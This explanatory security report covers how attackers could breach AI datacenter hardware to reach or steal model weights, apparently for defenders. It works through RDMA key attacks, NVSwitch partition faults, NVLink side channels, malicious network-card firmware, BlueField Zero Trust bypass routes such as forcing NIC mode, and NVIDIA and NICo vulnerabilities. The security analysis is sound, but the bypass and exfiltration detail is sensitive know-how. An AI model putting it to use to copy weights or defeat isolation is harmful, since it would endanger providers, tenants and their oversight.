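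1. A program on B registers a buffer in GPU memory with B's network card. NVIDIA's driver gives the card's driver the buffer's PCIe addresses, either through a kernel module called nvidia-peermem or through a Linux feature called DMA-BUF.
2. B's card records the buffer's location and permissions and creates two keys. The local key (lkey) authorizes requests from B's own programs, and the remote key (rkey) authorizes requests from other machines.
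3. The program on B sends the buffer's address and rkey to A.
4. A's card reads the data from A's GPU and sends it to B with the address and the rkey.
5. B's card checks that the packets belong to an open connection and have the expected sequence numbers. It then looks up the rkey and checks that the address is inside the buffer and that the buffer accepts remote writes.
6. B's card writes the data to the GPU's memory window as peer-to-peer traffic.

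B's network card makes every check in step 5, so malicious firmware on that card could skip them all. It could write to any GPU memory it can reach over PCIe, or read the weights and send them out. With ACS disabled, the IOMMU would not stop it. At 400 Gb/s, the card could copy all 288 GB of a B300's memory in about six seconds, although a transfer that large might stand out on a monitored network.

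The damage could spread to other servers. When B's programs write to remote buffers, they give B's card the rkeys for those buffers. Malicious firmware could save these rkeys and use them to access the buffers, even on servers whose own cards are working correctly.

In the transfer above, a CPU still tells the network card to start, but newer software removes that step too. *SigmaTrace* (2026) describes how a GPU program can write its own network requests in GPU memory and then notify the card by writing to one of the card's registers. NVIDIA's NCCL library recently added this option, while AMD's equivalent library still uses CPU threads. When the GPU sends requests this way, security software on the host has even less to observe, since neither the request nor the data passes through the CPU.

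Confidential computing restricts PCIe access much more tightly. Everything that crosses PCIe goes through encrypted staging buffers in host memory, which slows transfers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured copies from the host to a B300 with a single program context at 55.5 GB/s with the protection off and 11.3 GB/s with it on. Running many processes at once raised the rate with protection on to 34.2 GB/s.

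### Attacks on RDMA memory keys

An attacker may be able to misuse RDMA without tampering with any firmware. Anyone who has a buffer's address and a valid rkey for it can read or write the buffer, and the card requires no other proof of identity, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). The operating system can't intervene because RDMA bypasses it.

*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) argues that attackers can guess rkeys, but it did not build an attack. Many RDMA storage systems register a few very large buffers, which makes guessing easier and lets one correct guess expose a lot of memory. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites studies that hijacked existing RDMA connections, and concludes that rkeys and sequence numbers are not enough protection.

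*NeVerMore* (2022) demonstrates an attack in which a user without administrator rights inserts packets into the RDMA connection of another user on the same machine. The operating system prevents this on normal network connections, but with RDMA the attacker can create a second connection to the same remote endpoint as the victim's. RDMA packets don't include the sender's connection number, so the remote card cannot distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's.

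*NeVerMore* targets networked storage, but GPU buffers use the same keys and checks, so they are probably vulnerable in the same way. Operators can reduce the risk by issuing short-lived keys for small buffers and by keeping tenants on separate parts of the network. Short-lived keys don't help against malicious firmware on the receiving card, which can accept a request with no valid key.

### Who controls the NVSwitches

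Over NVLink, a program on one GPU can read and write another GPU's memory almost as if it were local. These requests don't use PCIe, so they bypass the IOMMU. The sending GPU's page tables determine which addresses a program can use, and the routing tables in the NVSwitch chips determine which GPUs it can reach.

On a B300 server, the NVSwitches don't appear as PCIe devices. The host reaches them through a ConnectX-7 chip on the GPU board, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide. This chip has the same hardware as an ordinary ConnectX-7 network card and differs only in some identifying data set at the factory. An attacker who wants to control the switches could therefore target the ConnectX-7's firmware as well as the switches' own.

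Two programs on the CPU side decide how the switches behave. NVLink Subnet Manager writes the routing tables. Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs and divides them into partitions, groups of GPUs that can communicate over NVLink. Where Fabric Manager runs depends on how the provider rents out the server:

- With full passthrough, a tenant on a B300 gets either all eight GPUs and control of the switches, or one GPU with NVLink disabled. The tenant with eight GPUs runs Fabric Manager.
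- With shared NVSwitches, the provider runs Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine. Before a tenant starts, Fabric Manager programs the switches to block access to GPUs outside the tenant's partition.
- With virtual GPUs, Fabric Manager runs on the host, and the routing tables block all traffic between GPUs until the provider activates a partition.

Older servers also allow passthrough with two or four GPUs, where the hypervisor has to filter the tenant's access to the switches' registers. NVIDIA warns providers to keep the tenant's other PCIe devices from reaching the switches, because such a device could use peer-to-peer traffic to bypass the filter and break isolation.

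Shared NVSwitches may give an attacker another way in. From the H100 onward, a tenant's GPUs send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager, partly so that it can adjust the switches to the workload. NVIDIA chose this design so that providers wouldn't have to build anything themselves. But it also lets a tenant send input to the program that isolates tenants from each other, so a bug in the code that reads those packets could be serious.

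### What a fault in the partitions would expose

If Fabric Manager or the switch firmware mistakenly set up a route between two tenants' GPUs, one tenant might be able to read or change the other's weights. No code would have to run on the victim's host, and the IOMMU would report nothing. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine on a B300. At that rate, copying a GPU's entire memory takes just over half a second.

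Such a fault would be hard to notice. NVIDIA's nvswitch-audit tool reads the routing tables and lists which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition changes, but it works only on earlier servers, not the B200 or B300. Yin and Wang found that a confidential tenant can verify its own GPUs but gets no signed evidence of which Fabric Manager is running or how it has programmed the switches. They ran several isolated tenants side by side on one B300, so the partitions work in normal use, but a tenant has to trust the provider to keep them working.

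NVIDIA's larger GB200 and GB300 systems connect the GPUs of many servers through separate NVLink switches, which run a full operating system called NVOS. NVIDIA says that no communication path exists between GPUs in different partitions. However, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the system starts with a default partition that lets all connected GPUs communicate, so an administrator has to create separate partitions to isolate GPUs from each other. NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management* warns that changing partitions disrupts running workloads, which gives administrators a reason to delay doing so.

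### Known vulnerabilities in NVLink switches

Most of the publicly known vulnerabilities in these switches are in their management software. The most serious is in the interface for configuring NVOS, where a user with few privileges could run an unauthorized command and gain more privileges. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33179* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.0 out of 10 and lists GB200 and GB300 systems as affected. Administrators can manage partitions from the NVOS command line, so an attacker who gained enough privileges could probably remove the isolation between two tenants.

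Another NVOS flaw, from August 2026, affects switches set to accept only key-based logins. An administrator can accidentally turn on a second login method, which an attacker may be able to use if nobody has changed the default password. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1.

Only one of the published flaws concerns the switch chip itself. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes a wrong setting in LS10, the Hopper-generation NVSwitch chip, that could let a local attacker turn on an unsafe level of debug access. NVIDIA rated the flaw 4.2 and listed denial of service as the likely result, with no loss of confidentiality. That assessment may be right, but debug access often reveals more than its designers expect, and NVIDIA has published too little about the chip for outsiders to check. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had no evidence that attackers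 were using this flaw or CVE-2025-33179 when it assessed them.

### Spying on GPUs that share a link

GPUs can also leak information over NVLink even when the partitions and page tables work correctly. These attacks measure delays or traffic and don't read the other GPU's memory. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) sent 45.5 kilobits per second by slowing down a shared NVLink connection in a pattern that a program on another GPU could detect. They could also identify which application a victim was running.

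*NVBleed* (2025) found a similar leak between two virtual machines and used it to recognize 3D characters the victim's GPU was drawing. The study did not test NVSwitches or the NVLink version in the A100, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on current servers.

*PAGE404* (2026) examines a different link on newer hardware, the one between the CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's GH200. It exploits the way the chip moves pages of memory between the two. Programs in separate Multi-Instance GPU slices could exchange 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 percent, and a spying program could distinguish ten types of workload with 94 percent accuracy.

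These attacks are impractical for stealing a large model and more useful for learning what a neighbor is running. At 45.5 kilobits per second, a 14 GB model would take about four weeks to send, and the attacker would already need a program on the victim's side that could read the weights.

### The routes compared

The table's last column shows what a server loses when each route is closed or, for peer-to-peer traffic, forced through the IOMMU. The NVLink figure compares the 510 GB/s between two B300s with the 55.5 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured over PCIe.

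| Route | What limits access | Whether the IOMMU sees it | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe peer-to-peer | ACS in the PCIe switches, together with the IOMMU | Only if ACS redirects it | A drop from 390 to 85 Gb/s in Yan's test |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Memory keys, which the network card checks, then the same limits as peer-to-peer | Only the last step over PCIe, and only if ACS redirects it | An extra copy through host memory for each transfer |
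| NVLink | GPU page tables and the NVSwitch routing tables | No | Transfers between GPUs about nine times slower, over PCIe |

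## Network card firmware: malicious images and remote exploits

A network card processes packets from machines its owner doesn't control, and it can write to the host's memory. A bug in its firmware can therefore let an attacker on the network take over a server even if the operating system has no flaw. French researchers demonstrated this in 2010 on a Broadcom card. Newer cards are much better at rejecting altered firmware, but in July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed two flaws that may let a tenant run code on ConnectX cards.

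### A login packet that took over a PC

In *Can you still trust your network card?*, Duflot, Perez and colleagues at ANSSI, the French government's information security agency, describe an attack on Broadcom's NetXtreme cards, which HP and Dell built into many of their PCs. A NetXtreme card has a small processor that can read every packet going in or out. The processor also connects to the SMBus, a simple motherboard bus that carries fault reports and power commands.

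Administrators could use Alert Standard Format (ASF) to check on or restart a PC remotely, even after its operating system had crashed or its disk had failed. The network card therefore had to answer management messages itself. It inspected incoming packets, kept those addressed to the management ports and passed the rest to the host.

The flaw was in how the firmware handled the user name that the administrator's computer sends at login. The ASF standard limits the name to 16 characters, but its one-byte length field allows values up to 255. The firmware didn't enforce the limit, so a longer name overflowed its buffer. When the team first tried this, the card crashed, and the host could still send packets but no longer receive them.

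To find out what had happened, the team built a debugger that ran the card's processor one instruction at a time from the host. The long user name had overwritten a return address, just as Pry's oversized signature later did on the GA100. By choosing the new address, the team could run its own code on the card. The user name had room for only a few instructions, but these could find and start a longer program from a packet the team had sent earlier. The overflow happened before the card checked who was logging in, so the attacker didn't need a key.

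The team then used DMA to get from the card into the kernel. When a packet arrives, the card looks up where in host memory to put it. The attack code changed that address, so the card wrote the next packet wherever the attacker wanted. In the demonstration, the team put a small program into the memory of a running Linux system and altered the kernel's handling of pings to call it. A special ping then opened a remote shell.

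An IOMMU could have blocked that write, but an attacker who controls only the card can still redirect the PC's traffic or interfere with the setup of encrypted connections. On Dell PCs, the team could also turn the power on and off. Dell had disabled remote power control by removing the commands from the management protocol, but the card was still connected to the SMBus.

The flaw, CVE-2010-0104, put relatively few computers at risk because few cards supported ASF and fewer had it turned on. The vendors released a patch, and the team also recommended disabling ASF, blocking its ports and using an IOMMU. The team expected more such problems because newer management protocols were far more complex. AI servers are now mostly managed remotely through the BMC, whose firmware has had a login flaw too.

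### Replacing the firmware

An attacker who controls the host can run code on a NetXtreme card without exploiting a bug. The card keeps its firmware in an EEPROM, a small non-volatile memory chip that the host can read and write through the card's registers. *Closer to metal* (Delugré, 2011) explains how to write new firmware for the card from scratch.

At start-up, code in the card's read-only memory loads a first program from the EEPROM. This program sets up the hardware and loads the main firmware. Each part of the EEPROM ends with a CRC32, a checksum for catching accidental errors. It offers no protection against an attacker, who can change the firmware and calculate a new CRC32.

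The new firmware, its stack and incoming packets all had to fit in 48 KB of memory. This was enough for a rootkit that starts before the operating system and stays on the network while the PC is shut down. The rootkit can request an address from the network or derive its settings from other packets, and it can send data under a false hardware address. It can also read and write host memory by DMA, although Delugré warns that this is much harder in practice than in theory.

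Arrigo Triulzi had presented similar work in 2008, in a talk that Delugré lists as "A SSH server in your NIC". Triulzi also described putting altered firmware on two network cards in the same firewall, so that they could pass packets to each other directly over the PCI bus without the firewall's software inspecting them. GPU servers now routinely use this kind of direct transfer, so an altered card could hide its transfers among legitimate ones.

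The two kinds of attack can also be combined. Duflot and colleagues point out that an attacker who had taken over the card with a login packet could then rewrite its stored firmware to make the break-in last.

Owners can use the same access for their own purposes. *Adventures in Reverse Engineering Broadcom NIC Firmware* (Landau, 2023) describes work to replace a Broadcom card's firmware with an open-source version. Much of this research has been on Broadcom cards, probably because the company published detailed specifications for open-source driver developers.

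### Watching the card from the host

In *What if you can't trust your network card?* (2011), Duflot, Perez and Morin tried to detect such attacks as they happened. One existing method has a device calculate a checksum over its entire memory. On a keyboard, this took up to two seconds, during which the keyboard didn't respond. Malware could also pass the check by keeping a compressed copy of the original code. They doubted that the method would suit a network card.

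Its own monitor, NAVIS, ran on the host and used the debugger from the earlier attack. It stepped through the firmware's instructions and made three checks:

- The instruction had to be in a part of memory that normally holds code. The team had mapped these areas by recording the card during downloads, remote logins and genuine ASF sessions.
- The instruction had to match a clean copy of the firmware.
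- When a function ended, the processor had to return to the place that had called it. NAVIS kept its own list of return addresses on the host, where the card's firmware couldn't change them.

If a check failed, NAVIS could stop the card's processor. It detected all three attack programs the team sent and raised no false alarms during several days of ordinary use. The test was small, covering one laptop and a single known flaw, and the team acknowledged that its assessment of how well NAVIS would detect other attacks relied mostly on reasoning.

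NAVIS kept one of the host's CPU cores fully busy even when no traffic arrived. Ordinary traffic still reached 250,000 packets per second, the most the test could generate, because the firmware handled only management packets. On the ASF port, where the firmware had to examine every packet, the rate fell from about 11,000 packets per second to about 250. That would be far too slow for a card whose firmware handles a large share of its traffic.

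An attack that only changed data, without redirecting the processor, would have escaped all three checks. The third check also depended on the firmware being simple. The firmware ran as a single thread and always called functions at fixed addresses, which made it fairly easy to predict where each function should return.

NAVIS needed the host to be able to pause the card's processor and read its memory. The same access let Delugré study and replace the firmware, so manufacturers have a good reason to remove that access. Without it, the host cannot independently check what the card is doing and has to rely on the card's own reports.

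### Spying through the CPU cache

Altered firmware may be able to gather information about a program without reading its memory. *NICraft* (2025) describes how a malicious network card can detect which parts of memory a program is using by measuring the program's effect on the CPU's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

The attack uses Prime+Probe. The cache is divided into many small sections, and each memory address belongs to one of them. An attacker fills a section with their own data, waits, and then measures how long reading it again takes. If the read is slow, another program has probably used the same section and pushed the attacker's data out.

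A network card can't run code on the CPU, so the attack relies on work that the operating system does for every card. The operating system stores the fragments of a split packet until it can reassemble them. Malicious firmware can invent fragments and choose when to deliver them, which presumably lets it control which memory the operating system accesses and time the result.

In one test, the card detected when 20 people were typing with a precision of more than 96 percent. In another, a program on the host and the card exchanged secret messages that bypassed the firewall, at 0.1 bits per second in one direction and 0.76 in the other. These rates are enough to steal small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 43 minutes to send at the slower rate, but a 14 GB model would take more than 4,000 years even at the faster one.

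The IOMMU probably wouldn't stop the attack, since the card can deliver the fragments to buffers it is allowed to use. Encrypting network traffic wouldn't help either, because the leak comes from the program's use of memory.

An attacker can get some of the same information without altering any firmware. Many Intel processors let network cards write incoming packets directly into the CPU's cache, a feature called DDIO. *NetCAT*, from the VUSec research group in Amsterdam, exploits DDIO from another machine just by sending packets to the server. It measures when each packet of someone else's SSH session arrives. An interactive session sends a packet for each key press, so the arrival times reveal the rhythm of the typing.

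### What signed firmware stops

ConnectX cards with secure firmware update reject unsigned images and stop the host from writing directly to the flash. The table compares how these protections would affect the earlier attacks.

| Attack | Where the attacker starts | Effect of signed firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Delugré's rootkit | Administrator on the host | Stops it, because the card rejects the image |
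| The ASF login packet | Another machine on the network | Doesn't stop the takeover, but can prevent a lasting change to the firmware |
| NICraft | Malicious firmware on the card | Blocks a malicious image, but not malicious code that gets in through a bug |
| NetCAT | Another machine on the network | None, because the attack doesn't alter firmware |

Signing reliably prevents lasting changes to the firmware only if the card also checks the signature at start-up, because code already running on the card might be able to write to the flash itself.

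The card's signature check doesn't cover the expansion ROM, a small program that ConnectX cards supply and the host's CPU runs at start-up, for example to load an operating system over the network. The host's Secure Boot feature checks this program instead. NVIDIA tells administrators in its *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* to add a new Microsoft certificate to their servers, because the expansion ROM in firmware from October 2025 onward won't load without it.

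Bugs remain the main way to bypass firmware signing. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw in the management interface of ConnectX and BlueField cards that could let an attacker with high privileges run arbitrary code. A host administrator who exploited it might not need an altered firmware image.

The code that handles incoming packets has had bugs too. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* list a fix for the card's packet parser, which read memory before anything had been stored there and had a reversed check on the field that identifies a packet's protocol. NVIDIA found the problem in a version from October 2025. It doesn't say whether an attacker could have exploited it, and reading leftover memory is usually less serious than writing past a buffer. But any machine that can send packets to the card may be able to reach code like this.

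### How a tenant can reach the firmware

A tenant with a virtual function can send commands to the card's firmware as well as packets. Fixed circuits on a ConnectX card handle most ordinary traffic, but the driver must set up queues and register memory through the command interface before it can use them. The driver writes a command and its data into memory and notifies the card, and the firmware carries out the command and returns a result.

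Each tenant's driver needs these commands, so the firmware must accept them from virtual functions as well as from the host. A two-port ConnectX-7 supports up to 254 virtual functions, according to NVIDIA, and they all share the card's firmware.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's description of a flaw in this interface. A user with access to a virtual function can send a crafted command that makes the firmware write outside the intended memory, which may let the user run code on the card. NVIDIA published the flaw on July 1, 2026, along with CVE-2025-23351, which has the same description. It hasn't named the faulty commands. NVIDIA's acknowledgements list no outside researcher for either flaw, so its own staff may have found them.

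Both flaws have a severity of 9.0 out of 10, the lowest score that counts as critical. NVIDIA rated the attack as easy, requiring only low privileges, and assumed the damage could spread beyond the card. It also classed the attacker as someone on a neighboring network, although the description refers to a local user. Changing that to local access would lower the score to 8.8, which counts as "high". The difference matters little in practice, but some companies patch critical flaws faster.

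### Who is exposed next

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) lists virtual machines and containers with a virtual function as possible starting points for an attack, and warns that it could affect other tenants. A provider that gives each customer a virtual function on a shared card is therefore at the greatest risk.

The other tenants on the card would be exposed first. Their packets pass through it, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could read or change anything they hadn't encrypted. The attacker could probably also reach their memory. The card supplies the identifiers for all its virtual functions, so firmware that can build its own requests could use another tenant's identifier. The IOMMU would then allow access to the memory of that tenant's virtual machine. A PCIe switch that checks identifiers would let the request through, because the identifier belongs to that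 card.

The hypervisor's safety depends on the IOMMU's mode. In pass-through mode, compromised firmware could reach all of the host's memory by sending requests as the PCIe function that the host uses. Strict mode would greatly limit that access, unless the card can use Address Translation Services (ATS).

If another tenant uses GPUDirect RDMA, the attacker could also reach buffers in that tenant's GPU memory, which may hold model weights.

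All of this assumes the attacker can turn an out-of-bounds write into full control of the card, which NVIDIA considers possible but nobody has publicly demonstrated. A less skilled attacker might only crash the firmware, but that could still disconnect every tenant on the card.

Customers who rent a whole server have less to gain, but they might still use such a flaw to attack the provider's network or the next customer. The same flaws affect BlueField cards, where they matter more because providers often use those cards to keep tenants from controlling the server.

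### Finding out whether a card is affected

NVIDIA supplied the version limits in the public record. They apply to both ConnectX and BlueField cards:

| Release series | Affected versions |
|---|---|
| Regular releases | Before 46.3008 |
| 2022 long-term support | Before 35.8002 |
| 2023 long-term support | Before 39.8002 |
| 2024 long-term support | Before 43.8002 |

A card's full version number begins with a number for its model, such as 28 for the ConnectX-7. Positive Technologies reports that no information about a fixed version is available, but NVIDIA's limits imply that these versions contain the fix.

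NVIDIA had released at least some of the fixes more than nine months before it disclosed the flaws. The release notes for ConnectX-7 version 28.43.8002, dated September 17, 2025, mention only reliability improvements and "security hardening enhancements". NVIDIA states that the matching ConnectX-6 release includes no bug fixes. Saying little gave customers time to update before attackers knew what to look for, but it also gave administrators who read the notes no reason to treat the update as urgent. An attacker who compared the old and new firmware might have found the flaws before NVIDIA disclosed them.

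Version numbers can also be misleading. In January 2026, NVIDIA released version 28.39.5124 in its 2023 series and 28.43.4100 in its 2024 series. Both came out after the fixed versions but have lower numbers, so a scanner that compares versions with the published limits will report them as vulnerable. They probably include the fixes, because NVIDIA describes them with the same security note, but it uses that wording so often that the note is weak evidence.

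For most recent cards, the simplest solution is to move to the long-term series that began in October 2025. NVIDIA's release table lists the series' first ConnectX-7 version as 28.47.1026, which is above the limit for regular releases. The table also covers the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, but not the original ConnectX-6, so owners of that card would need to install 20.43.8002 or ask NVIDIA which later versions are safe.

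## BlueField DPUs as a security boundary and as a target

Cloud providers put DPUs in their servers so that a tenant's host does not control its own network connection. Without a DPU, the firewall, the virtual network that separates customers, and the connection to remote storage usually run as software on the host. A customer who rents the whole server can change that software, and so can a customer who breaks out of a virtual machine. A BlueField moves these functions to a separate computer that the provider controls.

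*SADRA* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for data centers whose servers share resources over a network, argues for checking requests on the DPU. The DPU checks every remote request, and the host can submit requests but cannot change the checks. These are two of the three requirements in the classic definition of a reference monitor. The third is that the component be small enough to analyze completely, and a BlueField is far from meeting it because it runs Linux and a growing set of services.

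### How a BlueField controls the host's traffic

A BlueField contains a hardware switch that its Arm cores program. When the host opens a connection, the first packet goes to a virtual switch on the Arm cores, which checks it against the provider's rules. If the rules allow the connection, the virtual switch usually adds an entry to the hardware switch, which then forwards later packets faster, without passing them through the Arm cores. Monitoring software on those cores may therefore receive only the start of each connection unless the provider sends it more of the traffic.

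The card blocks the host's network access at start-up until the virtual switch has loaded its rules. It can also present network storage to the host as a local NVMe drive, so the host never needs the storage system's password.

A BlueField controls only the traffic that passes through it. Traffic through the ConnectX-8 cards in a DGX B300 bypasses it, so a provider has to separate tenants on the network those cards connect to by other means.

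### NIC mode, DPU mode and Zero Trust

The card's operating mode determines how much power the host keeps. The table follows NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, with emulated devices added.

| Mode | Who controls the network | What the host can reach | Can the host leave this mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The host | The same functions as on a ConnectX card | Yes, by default |
| DPU mode | The Arm cores | Network functions, emulated devices, firmware updates and several management channels | Yes, by default |
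| Zero Trust | The Arm cores | Network functions and emulated devices, plus any management channel the provider leaves open | No |

In NIC mode, the BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive. This saves power and improves network performance, but it leaves the provider with no separate computer on which to enforce its rules.

NVIDIA describes DPU mode as "host-trusted", which makes it a weaker security boundary than it may appear. By default, an administrator on the host can switch the card to NIC mode with one command. After a reset, the host controls the network directly and the provider's firewall no longer runs. The provider can block this command on the host, but NVIDIA lists no way to block the equivalent command from the server's BMC. An attacker who controlled the BMC could probably switch the card to NIC mode from there.

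In DPU mode, the host also has several management channels to the card. The most powerful is RShim, which gives the host a console on the card and lets it install a new operating system. The BlueField-3's signature checks should stop an altered boot image, but a genuine one could be enough for an attacker, because reinstalling the card would probably erase the provider's rules and leave the default ones, which let the host's traffic through.

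Zero Trust is a restricted version of DPU mode for hosts that the provider doesn't trust. It can disable RShim and the firmware's debugging tracer, hide the hardware counters, stop the host from taking ownership of the network port, and block firmware updates from the host. The provider can set these restrictions individually, so two cards in Zero Trust mode may not be equally protected. NVIDIA's example command has options for the first four restrictions but not for blocking firmware updates. The mode may block updates anyway, but the provider should test this before giving a tenant the server.

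An administrator on the card's Arm cores can turn Zero Trust mode off with one command, but the host can't. An attacker who took over the card could therefore restore the host privileges that the mode removed. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, operators manage the card through its own BMC over a separate network, which keeps the host out of routine administration.

Zero Trust leaves the network functions and emulated devices open because the tenant needs them. The card has to process the commands the tenant sends through them, and a bug in the code that processes those commands could let an attacker cross the boundary from inside.

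### How AWS Nitro differs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built its cloud around the same idea. Each modern server has one or more Nitro Cards, which handle its networking and remote storage. Customers' workloads run on the main board and connect to the outside only through the cards.

AWS's Nitro System controls more of the server than a BlueField does. According to *The components of the Nitro System*, the main card, the Nitro Controller, keeps the server's firmware on its own encrypted drive. A separate Nitro Security Chip on the main board holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset until the Controller has checked their firmware. The chip then intercepts attempts to write to the board's flash memory, so even a customer who has the whole server to themselves can't change the firmware. A BlueField doesn't control the main board this way, so the operator needs other hardware and software to protect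 the board.

AWS designs the hardware and firmware of its cards for its own use and says it allows nobody, including its employees, administrative access. NVIDIA sells BlueField as a general-purpose computer that each provider can log in to and load with its own software. This gives the provider more ways to inspect the card, but also gives an attacker more code to exploit and more accounts to steal.

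AWS has proved mathematically that the Nitro Controller's code for reading control messages has no memory-safety errors. This rules out a large class of attacks from the management network. But the proof as stated doesn't cover the storage and network interfaces through which tenants can send commands to Nitro Cards, much as they can to a BlueField.

Most of the evidence for Nitro comes from AWS. In conference slides, AWS (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group affirmed all of Nitro's security claims in 2023. NCC Group describes a narrower review, which checked claims about the design of Nitro's administrative interfaces and the processes for developing and running them. The review is useful evidence about whether AWS staff can reach customers' data, but it provides little evidence about bugs in the cards' firmware.

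### Flaws that crossed the boundary

NVIDIA has disclosed failures in these restrictions. GCVE's *CVE-2023-25519* (2023) describes a flaw that let a restricted host gain privileges by causing a "user management error". The attacker needed only a low-privileged account on the host. NVIDIA rated the severity 7.8 out of 10 and listed all three BlueField generations as affected. For the original BlueField, the entry covers every version after 18.24.1000 and lists no fixed version, so some owners may have no update to install.

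A similar flaw followed in November 2024. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-0106 Detail* (2024), the firmware mishandled cases where the attacker lacked sufficient privileges. An attacker could disrupt the card, tamper with data and read a limited amount of information. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0106* (2024) lists NVIDIA's score as 8.7. Although the attacker could read less than in the 2023 flaw, the score is higher because NVIDIA assumed the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

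The public descriptions don't identify the faulty commands, so outsiders can't tell whether both flaws are in the same part of the firmware. CISA knew of no attacks using either flaw when it assessed them. Another BlueField flaw, CVE-2025-23256, let attackers manipulate data, and heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous in a group of NVIDIA networking flaws.

CVE-2026-65094, which NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026, is more serious because an attacker can start from a virtual machine. It affects VIRTIO-Net, the BlueField-3 software that emulates a virtio network card. Virtio is a standard interface for virtual devices, so a virtual machine can use the card without an NVIDIA driver. On a server without a DPU, the hypervisor normally provides the virtio card. When a BlueField provides it instead, the virtual machine's messages go directly to the DPU.

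An attacker with few privileges in a virtual machine can send a crafted message that makes VIRTIO-Net write data they choose to an address they choose. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that this can let the attacker run code, and gives the severity as 9.0. CVE-2025-23350, the ConnectX flaw that a tenant can reach through a virtual function, has the same score. The VIRTIO-Net flaw is probably easier to exploit, because an attacker who can choose the address doesn't have to arrange the memory around a buffer first.

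Zero Trust would not stop this attack, because the virtual machine is using a device the provider gave it. The hypervisor is unlikely to stop it either if it doesn't see the messages. What the attacker gains depends on where the faulty code runs. If it runs on the Arm cores with administrator rights, the attacker could rewrite the virtual switch's rules, read other tenants' unencrypted traffic and turn off Zero Trust.

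NVIDIA found the flaw itself and knew of no attacks at the time. It released updates on July 28, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). VIRTIO-Net has its own version numbers, so an operator who had just updated the card's network firmware against CVE-2025-23350 would have to check VIRTIO-Net separately.

### The software that controls the DPUs

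A provider with thousands of DPUs needs a central system to configure them, such as NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo). According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, NICo installs the DPUs' operating systems and firmware, manages the passwords for the servers' BMCs and start-up firmware, separates tenants on the network, and wipes servers between customers. An agent on each DPU fetches its network configuration from a central service every 30 seconds and applies it.

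NVIDIA's *Overview* gives NICo's first principle as "The machine is untrustworthy," where the machine is the tenant's host. But the DPUs have to trust the central service, so an attacker who controlled it could probably connect two tenants' networks or install other software on the cards without needing a firmware bug. NICo also manages the NVLink partitions that keep one tenant's GPUs from reaching another's, because a BlueField's own network rules don't cover NVLink traffic.

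On September 22, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in NICo. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that they affect versions up to 1.9. The most serious, CVE-2026-65113, is a hard-coded credential, which is a password or key built into the software. Every installation may share it, and changing the administrator's password doesn't help. Because NICo is open source, anyone may have been able to find the credential by reading the code. The vulnerability's severity score of 9.8 means that an attacker on the network needs no account or help from a user to exploit it.

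Three of the five high-severity flaws were a function with no login check, a faulty login check and poor validation of certificates. NICo's services use certificates to identify each other, so a mistake in checking them could let an attacker impersonate a service. The other two high-severity flaws let attackers insert commands into database queries or the operating system. The remaining eight flaws had medium severity. These kinds of mistakes are familiar in web and server software, and an attacker needs no knowledge of DPU hardware to exploit them.

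NVIDIA fixed the flaws in NICo 2.0. It released version 2.1 on August 31, so operators who updated promptly had the fixes at least three weeks before the announcement. In August, NVIDIA also disclosed a similar mistake in UFM, its software for managing InfiniBand networks, which had a hard-coded encryption key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) lists that flaw as medium severity.

A provider's exposure depended on its network. A tenant should not be able to reach NICo's central service directly if the provider keeps management traffic separate. NICo still sends boot files to tenants' servers over HTTP and offers tenants live access to their servers' consoles. Two smaller services on each DPU also answer requests from the host. One assigns network addresses locally, which is sensible because those requests never reach the provider's underlying network.

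By contrast, Nitro components in AWS's *Passive communications design* never open outgoing connections during normal operation. A single service listens for commands and returns the results. Any outgoing connection is therefore suspicious, and AWS says its cards block and report attempts by hypervisor code to contact them.

A NICo agent, by contrast, regularly contacts the central service, so the card doesn't need to accept configuration commands from the network. But an attacker who took over one DPU would have a working connection to the system that controls the others. The damage would depend on how strictly the central service limits each agent's requests.

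### Isolation between programs on the card

An attacker who breaks into one service on a DPU may also be able to attack the others. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) finds poor isolation on commercial SmartNICs (programmable network cards, including DPUs). The cards have limited memory access controls and don't divide their shared hardware accelerators into separate virtual ones, so a bug in one program can put every other program on the card at risk.

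The survey cites attacks that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated on popular SmartNICs. One program could corrupt another's packets, steal another's traffic inspection rules, or block the card's internal bus. An attacker with stolen rules would know what a provider's monitoring looks for.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a hardware design called S-NIC to prevent these attacks. It restricts the processor's instruction set so that one program can't directly access another's data, and changes the underlying circuits so that programs can't learn about each other through shared parts such as caches. According to the survey, S-NIC needs little extra chip area and causes a modest loss of performance. An operator can't add it to an existing BlueField because it requires changes to the chip.

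Programs can also interfere with each other by using too much of a shared resource. *OSMOSIS* (2023) identifies three such resources: the card's processors, its DMA engine and its outgoing bandwidth. Dividing only the bandwidth fairly isn't enough, because a program that sends few packets may do heavy calculations on each one or move a lot of data to host memory. On a DPU that runs the firewall for a whole server, such an overload could slow or disconnect every tenant.

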